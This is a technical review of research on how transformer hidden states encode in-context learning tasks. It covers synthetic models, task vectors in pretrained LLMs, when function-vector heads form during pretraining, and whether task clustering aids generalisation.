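Here $d_0$ is the number of independent ways the predictions can vary, $k$ is the dimension of the task subspace, and $\delta$ is the largest prediction error. $L$ limits how strongly the later layers can magnify differences between states. The constants $c$ and $C$ depend on how quickly the predictions vary between tasks and how widely the states spread. When $d_0$ is much larger than $k$, the second term almost vanishes. The theorem covers discrete outputs, such as those of dice and Markov chains, and applies only to models that already predict well. It doesn't show that training will produce such a model, or in which direction the states will leave the task subspace.

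In the experiments, the average states for new tasks initially had a large component in the task subspace. With many minor tasks, this component shrank during training until the states were nearly at right angles to the subspace. That alone is weak evidence, because two random low-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles. The researchers therefore searched for the directions that mattered most for predicting new Markov chains. Early in training, these directions overlapped the task subspace five to nine times as much as random directions did, but the overlap fell to chance level as the models learned to extrapolate.

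A probe for the new chain's transition statistics relied mostly on directions in the task subspace in each of the first four layers, although by the third layer the directions that mattered for prediction lay outside it. Part of the state apparently encodes which known tasks the new chain resembles. A probe would find this information easily, but removing it does little harm to predictions for the new chain.

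To show this, the researchers removed either the task subspace or a small set of directions orthogonal to it. They chose the orthogonal directions for their effect on minor tasks and excluded most directions that encode the current token. The table gives the performance loss as a percentage of what the model normally gains from the context.

| Data | Task subspace removed: major tasks | Task subspace removed: new tasks | Other directions removed: major tasks | Other directions removed: new tasks |
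|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Removing the same number of random directions reduced performance on new tasks by only 2% to 3%. These results cover the middle layers, and the separation disappears in the last layers, where both methods contribute to the same output. The researchers had chosen the layers partly by looking at the effects, but they found the same separation when they fixed the layers in advance and used three new random seeds for dice and Markov chains.

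The intervention described as "removing" the relevant part of the state subtracts 1.5 to 2.5 times that part, which reverses it instead of setting it to zero. This may be why some losses exceed 100%. The random directions received the same treatment, so the comparison with them is still informative.

For dice, the directions used for new tasks increasingly encode how often each face has come up. In the later layers of the Markov model, they encode how often each token has followed the current one. In the regression model, they encode the prediction $\hat{w} \cdot x$ but almost nothing of the estimate $\hat{w}$ itself. So a model can solve a new regression task without keeping a description of the task in these directions, which fits the failure of insertion tests in deeper regression models.

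### Twelve pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For the known tasks, they used 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as antonyms and translation into French, and they made an unnatural counterpart for each, such as writing the input word twice or spelling the answer backwards. Each prompt contained 20 examples.

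In 11 of the models, the task subspace accounted for 51% to 67% of the variance in states for the known tasks at the best layer, and at most 12% for the unnatural tasks. The best layer was between 41% and 71% of the way through the model. The researchers also fitted each state as a mixture of five known tasks and checked whether the largest weight belonged to the right one. After one example, it did so no more often than chance. After four examples it did so at least 97% of the time, and after 20 it did so every time, in all 12 models.

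The exception is Gemma-3-4B, where the task subspace accounted for 70% of the variance for known tasks and 41% for unnatural ones. It accounted for 38% even for ordinary prose, because the model's hidden states share a large common direction whatever the input. Subtracting the prose figure leaves 32% for known tasks and about 4% for unnatural ones, a smaller separation than in the other models. Gemma-3-4B also had the highest typical accuracy on the word tasks, so a clear separation isn't necessary for good performance.

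Low overlap with the task subspace doesn't show that a task is new to the model, because a familiar task outside the set of 12 might overlap just as little. A useful control would leave out one familiar task at a time and compare its states with those for the unnatural tasks. The researchers did not steer or remove anything in the pretrained models, so it is unknown whether these models use two separate subspaces.

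### Personas as tasks

Another experiment used personas in place of dice. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received a list of first-person statements typical of one persona, followed by a request for another statement. Yan and colleagues built task vectors for three personas (psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness) and fitted each hidden state as a mixture of these vectors. The table shows the average weights for lists of psychopathy statements.

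| Statements in the prompt | Weight on psychopathy | Variance explained by the three vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 16% |
| 64 | 0.73 | 33% |
| 128 | 0.95 | 72% |

The states move from the centre of the triangle to the right corner, and the other two personas show the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives similar results. In a variant with yes-or-no questions, the weight in the Llama model also correlated strongly (0.92) with how firmly the model gave the answer that fitted the persona.

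The weight doesn't behave much like a posterior over three options, although the researchers treat it as the model's belief about the persona. After one statement, psychopathy has about 4/3 the weight of each alternative. If each of 16 independent statements multiplied the odds of psychopathy over each alternative by 4/3, those odds would reach about 100 to 1 and the weight would be 0.98, but the observed weight is 0.60. With 32 statements divided between psychopathy and interest in science, the weight rose almost in a straight line with the share of psychopathy statements, whereas a posterior would change steeply around the halfway point. The weight may therefore partly track the composition of the list. No exact posterior exists for comparison here, and Yan and colleagues call the evidence qualitative.

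### When the state keeps the whole history

In a dice sequence, the counts of each face contain everything relevant to the next roll. In a Markov chain, the task and the current token are enough to predict the next token. The mixture formula still largely works for chains that depend on several recent tokens, if its token term covers all of those tokens. For chains that depend on the last five tokens, the task and the current token left 77% of the variance unexplained, while the task and all five tokens left only 2%.

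Yan and colleagues also built a case with no such limit. Each task is one balanced string of 20 brackets, such as "(()())…", scattered in order among random tokens. The next bracket can depend on all the brackets before it. The full history of brackets left only about 3% of the variance unexplained. The number of brackets still open, an obvious short summary of that history, left 58% to 84% unexplained, depending on the layer.

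Here the hidden states cluster by history, meaning the sequence of brackets seen so far, rather than by task. After seven brackets there are 35 possible histories, and the final-layer states form 35 well-separated groups. A classifier using only two directions from these states identified the history with 98.6% accuracy. Two tasks that begin with the same seven brackets share a cluster after the seventh, and a single task moves to a different cluster after each bracket.

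This is a reasonable solution because the history, unlike the number of open brackets, determines which training strings are still possible. A clustering score against the task labels could therefore be low even though the states contain all the available evidence about the task. Averaging a task's states over the whole sequence would mix many different histories into one vector.

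## When task structure appears during pretraining

Task clusters can form within a few epochs in a small model that has little else to learn. A language model learns its tasks from general text, along with grammar, facts and whatever else helps it predict the next token. Retraining a large model just to measure its hidden states would cost too much, so researchers have used published checkpoints of open models to measure how well tasks separate and to find which attention heads carry task information and in what order models learn tasks. In most of these experiments the model infers the task from examples, so the results are weak evidence about whether differently worded instructions for the same task lead to similar states.

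### Separability across OLMo checkpoints

After studying their small regression models, Han and colleagues examined checkpoints of OLMo-7B from step 1,000 to step 500,000. They used two sets of six tasks. In one set, the model has to output the first noun, verb, adjective, adverb, preposition or pronoun in a sentence. In the other, it has to combine two five-digit binary numbers with a logical operator such as AND or XOR. Tasks in the same set share the same kind of input, so the input alone doesn't reveal the task. Each set also includes a "Null" class with random answers, which shows where the hidden states lie when there is no task to infer.

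Their measure, task decodability, is a nearest-neighbour score much like Wu and Varshney's. They collect 100 hidden states per task at the token just before the answer and compute the share of states whose task matches the most common task among their ten nearest neighbours. Guessing among six tasks and the Null class would give about 0.14. They compute the score at every layer and report the highest.

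With four examples per prompt, decodability and accuracy rose closely together over pretraining. This agrees with the regression models, where the tasks separated as the error fell. But the OLMo curves climb gradually, whereas the small models improved in abrupt steps. Han and colleagues suggest that a language model learns so many tasks at once that the individual changes are hard to disentangle. Averaging may also contribute, because an average over many tasks that begin to separate at different times would look smooth even if each task separated suddenly. In a regression experiment with six tasks, the model began to distinguish one task after about 100 epochs, another after about 200, and the other four around epoch 300.

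Training may improve decodability and accuracy independently, but comparing tasks within one finished model avoids this problem. Tasks with higher decodability tended to have higher accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and three Gemma-2 models. With ten examples, Llama-3.1-8B formed distinct clusters for AND, OR, nouns and pronouns, while XOR, XNOR, adjectives and prepositions overlapped with the Null class. Inserting a task's average hidden state improved performance by up to about 14% on well-separated tasks, but only by about 2% on tasks that overlapped with the Null class.

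Ambiguous prompts can't explain the overlap among the logical operators. Four examples show 20 pairs of digits, and if the digits are random, fewer than 1% of prompts fit more than one operator. Yet the average decodability of these tasks in Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.43, so the model often failed to form a distinct hidden state for the operator even though the prompt contained enough evidence to identify it. Han and colleagues suspect that AND and OR separate better because they are more common in text. If so, the OLMo curve depends heavily on which twelve tasks it averages, and rarer tasks would probably give a lower curve.

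### Attention heads that carry the task

Being able to decode task information doesn't show which parts of the network produce it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) looked for those parts by tracking two types of attention head through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models.

An induction head continues repeated patterns. If a prompt contains "France Paris" and later "France" again, the head attends from the second "France" to "Paris" and makes "Paris" more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines these heads by this copying behaviour and argues that they play a major role in in-context learning generally. But copying alone cannot give the capital of a country that the prompt hasn't mentioned before. The model needs information about the task to do that, and the function-vector heads supply it.

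Yin and Steinhardt give every head an induction score and a function-vector score. For the induction score, they repeat a sequence of 50 random tokens and measure how strongly the head attends from each repeated token to the token that followed it the first time. For the function-vector score, they use the same replacement test that Davidson and colleagues used to select heads. It measures how much substituting in the head's average output for a task raises the probability of the correct answer. They then follow the top 2% of heads on each score.

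| | Induction heads | Function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| Appear at about | Step 1,000 of 143,000 | Step 16,000 of 143,000 |
| Tokens processed by then | 2 billion | 34 billion |
| Score afterwards | Levels off or falls slightly | Rises until the end of training |
| Usual position | Early-middle layers | Slightly deeper |

(The token counts assume that Pythia's 300 billion training tokens are spread evenly over the steps. With only eight checkpoints, the starting points are approximate.)

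The finished models depend mainly on the function-vector heads. Across 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, replacing these heads' outputs with averages over all tasks sharply reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples. Doing the same to induction heads also reduced accuracy. But when the researchers left the top function-vector heads untouched, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy little more than disabling random heads. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, disabling either type had similar effects.

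Accuracy with examples in the prompt starts to rise at around step 1,000, when the induction heads appear and long before the function-vector heads do. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads cause this initial rise and function-vector heads cause the later improvement. This is plausible because a model can improve on some tasks just by copying, or by choosing among the answers already in the prompt. If so, accuracy should start to rise later on tasks that don't allow copying, but the published training curve can't show this because it averages over all the tasks.

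The earlier work also used a different measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In larger models, this measure depends more on induction heads than on function-vector heads. Two papers can therefore place the start of in-context learning at different points in training without contradicting each other.

Many heads change type during training. They begin with induction scores as high as those of the specialised induction heads, but these fall as their function-vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They think induction may be a simpler mechanism from which the model develops the more effective function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, a head might perform both functions throughout, and its induction score might fall only because its attention is spread over more uses. They consider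 this less likely because function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter for accuracy. Some function-vector heads never had a high induction score, so induction can't be a necessary stage for every head. A stronger test, which they leave to future work, would be to remove induction heads during training and check whether function-vector heads still form.

Todd and colleagues found that some of GPT-J's most important heads attend to the answers in a prompt much as induction heads would, but do not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. These heads could be former induction heads, or they could never have been induction heads, and we would need checkpoints from earlier in training to tell which.

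Task information may also appear before function-vector scores start to rise at step 16,000. A head scores high only if its output differs between tasks and later layers respond to the difference. Its outputs could therefore be grouped by task at step 4,000 while its score is still near zero, because later layers don't yet use the grouping. Clustering the head's outputs at each checkpoint would show whether the grouping forms before later layers use it. The same analysis would help determine whether a model identifies tasks before it can solve them, which Wu and Varshney's synthetic curves left open.

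### The order in which models learn tasks

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed a much larger set of tasks, made up of 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones that chain simple operations together.

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Gerund (simple) | run | running |
| Gerund, then upper case | run | RUNNING |
| Spanish to English, then reverse | hola | olleh |

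The models have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and come from OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Pythia, and the LLM360 project's Amber and Crystal. Liu and colleagues sampled about 20 checkpoints per model over at most the first trillion training tokens. They report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Either spacing is too wide to show when something like induction heads, which appear after 2 billion tokens, emerges.

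In one study, a task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeded a threshold, usually 80%. Spearman's rank correlation measured how similar the order of learning was in each pair of models, with 1 for identical orders and an average of 0 for unrelated ones. Over 45 pairs, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models first learned copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to, then changes of case, then changes of word form, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. They learned most of the composite tasks and the harder reasoning tasks last.

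The agreement depends on how "learned" is defined. In a comparison of 36 pairs, it was much weaker when a task counted as learned once the model reached a fraction of its own best accuracy on that task.

| Threshold | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
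| 80% of the model's best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues explain the drop by noting that a weak model can reach a fraction of its own best accuracy early and still do the task badly. They consider the fixed thresholds more meaningful because these mark when the model can do the computation.

Ties may also explain some of the agreement between models under a fixed threshold. Tasks that never reach the threshold all share last place in the order, so two models can agree strongly just because they fail at the same tasks. If the same half of the tasks stays unlearned in both models and the learned half comes in random order, the rank correlation is still about 0.86. If a fifth stays unlearned, it is about 0.48. A relative threshold removes this source of agreement, because every task with any correct answers eventually reaches a given fraction of its own maximum.

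Shared failures probably don't account for the whole correlation. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 50% should leave fewer tasks unlearned, but the correlation stayed just as high. Still, it would be useful to know the correlation for only the tasks both models learned. As it stands, the result supports a broad progression from easy to hard tasks better than a fixed order among tasks of similar difficulty.

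The progression doesn't seem to depend strongly on the training data. Amber trained mainly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code, yet their orders correlate at 0.87. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained some Pythia models on text in random order and others on text sorted by properties such as word frequency or the age at which people learn the words. All the models went through the same sequence of phases. These phases aren't tied to particular tasks, but their consistency is further evidence that the course of pretraining is fairly stable.

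### Composite tasks and their parts

If a model builds composite skills from simpler ones, it should learn the parts first. Liu and colleagues report that 54 of 76 composite tasks emerged no earlier than their parts. Of the rest, 19 emerged before one part and three before both. Liu and colleagues list only 38 composite tasks, exactly half that total, and don't explain the difference.

The rule is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a composite task passes even if it first reaches the threshold at the same checkpoint as its parts, or if the model never learns it. Twelve of the 38 listed tasks require reversing a word, and accuracy on such tasks was usually zero throughout training. If the total of 76 counts every composite task twice, these twelve account for 24 of the 54 successes. The other tasks, which could have failed the test, passed in 30 of 52 cases.

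Even 30 of 52 is well above chance. If a composite task and its two parts emerged in random order, the composite would come last a third of the time and first a third of the time, but it came first only three times. But this ordering doesn't show that the model uses the parts to solve the composite task. Tasks with more steps are harder to get right, and the measure counts only exact matches, so composite tasks would tend to emerge late even if the model learned each task separately.

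Some of the simple tasks also don't exactly match the steps in the composite tasks. The simple first-letter task asks for the first letter of a sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite tasks take the first letter of a single word. In all three cases where a composite task appeared before both of its parts, one of the parts was the first-letter task. The model may have found the first letter of a word easier, in which case these exceptions are weak evidence that a composite task can appear before its parts.

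### Predicting a learning curve from task vectors

Liu and colleagues then connect the order of learning to the hidden states. Their hypothesis is that tasks with similar internal representations have similar learning curves. To test it, they leave out one composite task at a time and predict its accuracy at every checkpoint from the curves of the other tasks. The procedure has these steps:

1. For each task, average the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, at one chosen layer, over prompts that the model answers correctly. Scale the resulting vector $v_i$ to length 1.
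2. Convert the distance between each pair of vectors into a similarity, $K_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical vectors.
3. Put the similarities between the omitted task $c$ and the other tasks in a vector $k$, and the similarities among the other tasks in a matrix $K$.
4. Calculate one weight per known task, and apply these weights to the known learning curves $a_i(t)$:

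$$w = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} k, \qquad \hat{a}_c(t) = \sum_i w_i\, a_i(t).$$

This is kernel ridge regression, where the small number $\lambda$ keeps the weights from becoming extreme. The weights are the same at every checkpoint $t$, so the prediction is a fixed mixture of curves already measured. Liu and colleagues call the vectors "function vectors", but in eight of the nine models they are averaged hidden states. The ninth, OLMo2-13B, uses the outputs of selected attention heads.

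As an invented example, suppose the omitted task is to translate a French word into English and put it in upper case. There are two known tasks, French-to-English translation and upper-case plurals, with similarities to the omitted task of 0.8 and 0.6 and a similarity to each other of 0.5. Leaving out the tiny effect of $\lambda$, the weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.5^2} \approx 0.67, \qquad w_2 = \frac{0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.5^2} \approx 0.27.$$

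The plural task gets much less weight because the translation task already covers part of what the plural and omitted tasks have in common. Multiplying the known accuracies by these weights gives the prediction.

| Training tokens | French to English | Upper-case plural | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 200 billion | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 800 billion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

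The real prediction for this task in OLMo2-7B, with all the other tasks available, had an $R^2$ of 0.99 and an average error of 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reverse translation, from English to French in upper case, was harder to predict, with an $R^2$ of 0.51 and an average error of 0.068. The mean $R^2$ over 26 composite tasks ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across the nine models. This count leaves out twelve tasks, presumably the reversal tasks, whose curves were nearly flat.

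The $R^2$ here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it measures only whether they have the same shape. If the actual accuracies are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, predictions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 get an $R^2$ of 1, even though they are off by 0.4 on average. Most learning curves also rise over training, so an unrelated task's curve might correlate well with the actual one. The natural baseline would be the average curve of all the other tasks, or the same regression with the vectors shuffled among tasks. Liu and colleagues report neither, which makes it hard to judge how much the hidden states contribute.

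They do repeat the predictions using only the simple tasks as known tasks. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | $R^2$, all other tasks | Error, all other tasks | $R^2$, simple tasks only | Error, simple tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.68 | 0.195 | 0.72 | 0.301 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.77 | 0.068 | 0.69 | 0.208 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.69 | 0.079 | 0.49 | 0.215 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.84 | 0.099 | 0.86 | 0.242 |

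Without the other composite tasks, the average error rose in all nine models, by a mean of 0.135, although $R^2$ sometimes improved slightly. So the simple tasks often predict the shape of the curve but not its height. Liu and colleagues conclude that composite tasks share something that their parts do not capture. A less interesting possibility is that the full set predicts better because it contains close relatives of each omitted task. For French to English in upper case, these include Spanish to English in upper case and French to English in lower case. A fairer test would omit each task together with all its close relatives.

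The regression also doesn't depend on tight clusters. In six of the nine models, $\sigma$ is so large that two vectors pointing in opposite directions would have a similarity of about 0.85 or more. In those models, the prediction uses small differences among all the tasks, much as a linear regression would, rather than a few near neighbours. The regression could therefore score well because learning curves vary smoothly across hidden-state space, even if the tasks don't form separate groups.

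### One set of vectors for the whole of training

Liu and colleagues use a single set of task vectors per model and don't state which checkpoint it comes from. A late checkpoint seems most likely, because the averages include only correctly answered prompts, and an early checkpoint would answer few correctly on most tasks. In the formula for the weights, only the known accuracies change with $t$.

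If the vectors come from the end of training, the result connects the final arrangement of the tasks with the order in which the model learned them, but doesn't show when the arrangement formed. Similar tasks might have had similar hidden states from early on and therefore improved together. Or the model might have learned them at the same time for another reason, such as their frequency in the training text, and their hidden states might have become similar only afterwards.

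The word "predict" needs the same caution. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could use their tasks to monitor whether a model is acquiring abilities on schedule. But the vector for a composite task requires prompts that the model already answers correctly, so a vector from a late checkpoint is computed after the rise in accuracy that it is supposed to predict. A real forecast would need vectors from an early checkpoint, and it would succeed only if they predicted how accuracy changed afterward.

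Recomputing the vectors at each checkpoint would show how the arrangement develops. One could measure how closely the similarities between tasks at 50 billion tokens match those at the end, and whether pairs of tasks become similar before or after their accuracies rise together. Recomputing could also reveal a temporary stage that a late set of vectors would miss, like the general solution that some small regression models learn and later lose. The averages would have to include all prompts, not only those the model answers correctly. Otherwise the early vectors would come from the few easiest prompts and the late ones from nearly all of them, so the vectors would change even if the hidden state for each prompt stayed the same.

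## Whether grouping by task helps generalisation

During training, hidden states separate by task while accuracy rises, but both could improve without one helping the other. Whether grouping helps may also depend on what is new about a prompt. For a model that has learned the capital and continent tasks, there are three main cases:

- A new wording of a known task, such as "Name the seat of government. France".
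- A new input to a known task, such as a country that never appeared with the capital task in training.
- A new task, such as giving a country's currency.

To handle a new wording of a known task, the model only has to produce a hidden state similar to those for familiar wordings. To handle a new input, it needs a rule that extends beyond the training examples, and some tasks have no such rule. Any word can be changed to upper case by the same rule, but no arrangement of hidden states will let the model name a country's capital city if it has never learned it. A new task has no cluster yet, so the clusters for known tasks could help the model or mislead it.

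Wu and Varshney deliberately test only new wordings. They draw each task's mappings at random, so a model could not work out a mapping missing from training. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) test the other two cases in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*

| Study | What is new in the test |
|---|---|
| Wu and Varshney | Instructions from familiar patterns |
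| Mittal and colleagues, regression and classification | Inputs from a distribution three times as wide |
| Mittal and colleagues, reasoning | New combinations of familiar parts |
| Yang and colleagues, small models with task vectors | Altered functions, noisy examples, changes of task within a prompt |

In regression, the distinction between a new input and a new task is less clear. Every prompt has its own vector $w$, so even the ordinary test uses functions that were not in the training data, though they come from the same distribution.

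### The argument from nearby states

Wu and Varshney's case that clustering helps with new instructions has three premises:

1. A new instruction leads to a hidden state close to training states for the same task.
2. Nearby training states indicate the right output.
3. Accuracy rises as the clusters become clearer.

The reported evidence for the first premise is that the percentage of an unseen prompt's ten nearest training states that share its task rises sharply during training. But these neighbours may all come from the prompt's own pattern.

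Wu and Varshney's test of generalisation has the same weakness. Every validation instruction comes from a pattern that appeared in training with all five mappings. A model could group states by pattern alone, learn the five answers for each pattern separately, and still get every validation prompt right. Grouping different patterns by task isn't necessary for this test, even if it makes learning easier.

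An experimenter could test whether grouping by task helps generalisation by withholding some combinations of pattern and input from training. For example, the training data could pair `[hpsw]+` with A, C, D and E but never with B, while pairing the other pattern for task 1 with all five inputs. The model would then have to use what it learned from the other pattern to answer "hppwB" with C. If grouping helps, models whose hidden states for the two patterns are closer together should answer more of these prompts correctly.

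To test the second premise, Wu and Varshney predicted the output token by a vote among the ten neighbours. They took the idea from earlier work in which language models predicted the next token by looking up similar contexts. The vote's accuracy rises during training until it levels off at a high value. It also rises from layer to layer. Wu and Varshney call this direct evidence of the advantages of task clusters.

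However, an accurate vote depends on neighbours having the same answer, which sharing a task doesn't guarantee. If the ten neighbours all came from the right task but were spread evenly over its five inputs, the right output would win only about one time in five. States grouped purely by answer would give a perfect vote even if they contained no task information.

The vote also shows only what someone could do with the hidden states. The model has no list of training states to search, and it computes its output through later layers and the output matrix. In the last layer, correct answers may even cause the grouping, rather than result from it. Once the model gives the right answers, states that lead to C all align well with C's row of the output matrix, which tends to make them neighbours.

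For the third premise, Wu and Varshney correlate clustering with task performance over all of training, separately for each layer. On the validation set, the correlation generally strengthens with depth, reaching more than 0.6 for accuracy and less than −0.6 for loss. But any two scores that rise during training will correlate. If one score jumps from low to high at epoch 20 and another at epoch 40, and neither changes otherwise, their correlation over 200 epochs is 0.67, whatever caused the jumps.

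The stronger correlation between clustering and accuracy in higher layers is also weak evidence. During training, clustering rises a great deal in those layers but hardly changes at layer 0, so layer 0 has little trend to share with accuracy. Correlating the changes from one epoch to the next, or comparing many models at the same epoch, would be more informative. Within a single checkpoint, one could also check whether the prompts that land in the wrong cluster are the ones the model gets wrong. Even then, an unclear instruction might cause both the wrong clustering and the wrong answer, so settling the question requires an intervention.

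### Pretraining on task identity

Wu and Varshney intervene by teaching a model the task labels before it sees any mappings. They add a special token to the end of each instruction and train the model to predict the task's label as the next token. The training loss covers both the instruction and the label. The model then trains on the usual sequences of instruction, input and output. Two stages of training are practical because the model is small, with hidden states of 256 numbers and about 3 million parameters.

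Wu and Varshney compare a model pretrained on instructions with labels to one with no pretraining and one pretrained on the instructions without labels. The model that learned the labels improves faster in the second stage and reaches higher validation accuracy than either alternative. The instruction-only model was also trained on the instruction language, so that training alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Wu and Varshney present the comparison as accuracy curves and describe repeated runs only for their main experiment, so it is hard to judge how much the gain would vary between runs.

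Task clusters do form during pretraining, but the labels also specify which patterns belong together before the model is trained on any outputs. The second stage therefore mainly has to teach the mappings, whereas the other two models also have to infer the grouping from them. A model with scattered states would have the same advantage if its later layers could read the task from those states.

The experiment changes both the information available to the model and the geometry of its hidden states. The label is the next token during pretraining, so the loss pushes states with the same label together, just as it groups states by answer in ordinary training. One control would give every pattern its own label. If that helped generalisation as much as shared labels do, the benefit would come from learning to recognise patterns rather than from grouping them by task.

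A harder control would keep the true labels but penalise the model for placing different patterns of one task close together. If the model could still predict the labels and learned the mappings just as quickly, the gain would come from the information in the labels. If learning slowed down, that would be evidence that the grouping itself helps, provided the penalty did not make training harder in other ways.

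### Training a task vector into place

Yang and colleagues change the training loss instead. They add a loss that rewards the model for storing the task in one state at a chosen layer $L$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(M_\theta(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(M_\theta([z, x_{\text{test}}];\, h_i^{L}),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the usual error when the model predicts the output for $x_{i+1}$ after seeing $i$ examples, which together form the prompt $P_i$. The second term is the error in an insertion test, where the hidden state $h_i^L$ from the $i$-th example replaces that of the placeholder $z$ that precedes a new input $x_{\text{test}}$. The model can predict $f(x_{\text{test}})$ well only if the inserted state contains the task. The gradient passes through this state to the weights that produced it.

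After this training, inserting a task vector at a middle or later layer of an eight-layer model works almost as well as giving the model the full set of examples. With ordinary training, it works no better than guessing. In a three-layer model, averaging states from five prompts is enough to match the performance with examples, whereas the ordinary model's task vectors remain slightly worse even with 50 prompts. This suggests that states for the same task become more alike in the features that later layers use.

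Performance with ordinary examples stays about the same on the three main kinds of task. Results on prompts unlike those in training are mixed but mostly favourable.

| Training task | Change in the test | Effect of the additional loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Output depends on the squares of the inputs | Slightly better, with the vector at layer 5 or 7 |
| Sine of $w \cdot x$ | Square root replaces the sine | Better |
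| Arithmetic rules on tokens | Task changes at the sixth position | Much better |
| Text from hidden Markov models | Random tokens with probability 0.1 | Better |
| Text from finite automata | 4 of 32 examples have random labels or another source | Better |

Yang and colleagues plot these errors but do not give the numbers, so the size of the gains is uncertain. The test with squares is also weak evidence about learning a new task. When inputs are symmetric around zero, $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated, so no linear rule can predict the output. A model that still applies linear regression can lower its error just by making smaller predictions. The gains are more convincing in the tests with random labels and changes of task, which examine how a model handles misleading examples of known kinds of task.

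The method has drawbacks. The developer has to choose a layer in advance, and the earliest layers work poorly. Training requires extra passes through the model for the inserted states. In linear regression, a task vector at layer 7 gave equal or slightly better results on most further tests, but the model was less robust to scaled-up weights and inputs.

The gains may not come entirely from the arrangement of the states either. The additional loss gives the model more predictions to learn from, and in the two text experiments it also uses extra samples from the same sources. The hidden Markov model even improved on ordinary prompts, as we would expect from any better training signal. A fair control would give the ordinary model the same additional test inputs and let it attend to the examples.

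### Knowing the task without solving it

Mittal and colleagues go further and force all task information through a bottleneck. One part of their model reads the examples $D$ and produces a short vector $u(D)$. A second part receives only that vector and the new input:

$$\hat{y} = g\big(x_{\text{new}},\, u(D)\big).$$

The second part can't attend to the examples, so it can't answer by comparing the new input with similar earlier inputs. In a standard transformer with about the same number of weights, the new input can attend to every example. The researchers expected the bottleneck to help on unfamiliar prompts, because a good estimate of the task should remain valid when the inputs change.

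Grouping by task did not help generalisation. Both models did well on prompts like those in training. Both did much worse on regression with more widely spread inputs, though the standard model was slightly less affected. They generalised fairly well, and similarly, on classification and on new combinations of familiar parts. One of the combination tests used data on gene activity, where the models had seen each gene switched off but had not seen every set of genes switched off together.

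In most experiments, a linear probe could recover the task's true parameters from the bottleneck vector $u(D)$. When the researchers changed this vector to encode another task, the model's predictions changed to suit that task. The researchers could not find states in the standard model that allowed the same control. Even so, the bottleneck model generalised no better than the standard model.

Two other versions of the model help explain why. In one, an additional loss trained $u(D)$ to encode the true task parameters. This made almost no difference, apart from small gains on pattern-completion puzzles like those in IQ tests. In the other, the researchers replaced the second part of the model with the correct formula, which for linear regression is the dot product of the new input and the weights recovered from $u(D)$. This substantially improved performance on unfamiliar prompts and essentially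 solved most of the tasks. The exception was regression on functions generated by a small neural network, whose many weights were too hard to infer from the examples.

Much of the difficulty comes from the larger standard deviation of the test inputs. If the input is a single normally distributed number, tripling its standard deviation puts about half of the test inputs outside the range that contained 95% of the training inputs. The model may estimate $w$ well, but it has only learned to approximate multiplication within the old range. Grouping the task states better would not fix that. This explanation also fits the one clear failure of Yang and colleagues' method, which came from scaling.

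All tokens in these models can attend to each other, so the models aren't causal transformers. They also make only one prediction per prompt. Most of the regression tasks vary continuously, so their states would form a smooth region rather than separate clusters. The result is therefore strong evidence that encoding the right task is not enough for generalisation, but weaker evidence on whether sharper clusters would help with new wordings.

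Another interpretation, from Han and colleagues, is that standard transformers already learn to encode the task, so a bottleneck adds little. This could explain why the two models perform alike, but not why both fail on distant inputs or why the correct formula helps so much. *Task-Level Contrastiveness for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2025) provides some support for this interpretation from outside language modelling. It tests a loss that explicitly separates task representations in systems that learn from a few examples in different domains. The loss helped less when the clusters had already formed without it.

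### Changing separation in a language model

Han and colleagues also intervened on Llama-3.1-8B, using their part-of-speech and binary-operator tasks. They tuned either the first ten or the last ten layers, and separately added a prompt to strengthen the cue to the task. Decodability is their nearest-neighbour measure of how well the tasks separate.

| Change | Parts of speech: decodability | Parts of speech: accuracy | Binary operators: decodability | Binary operators: accuracy |
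|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
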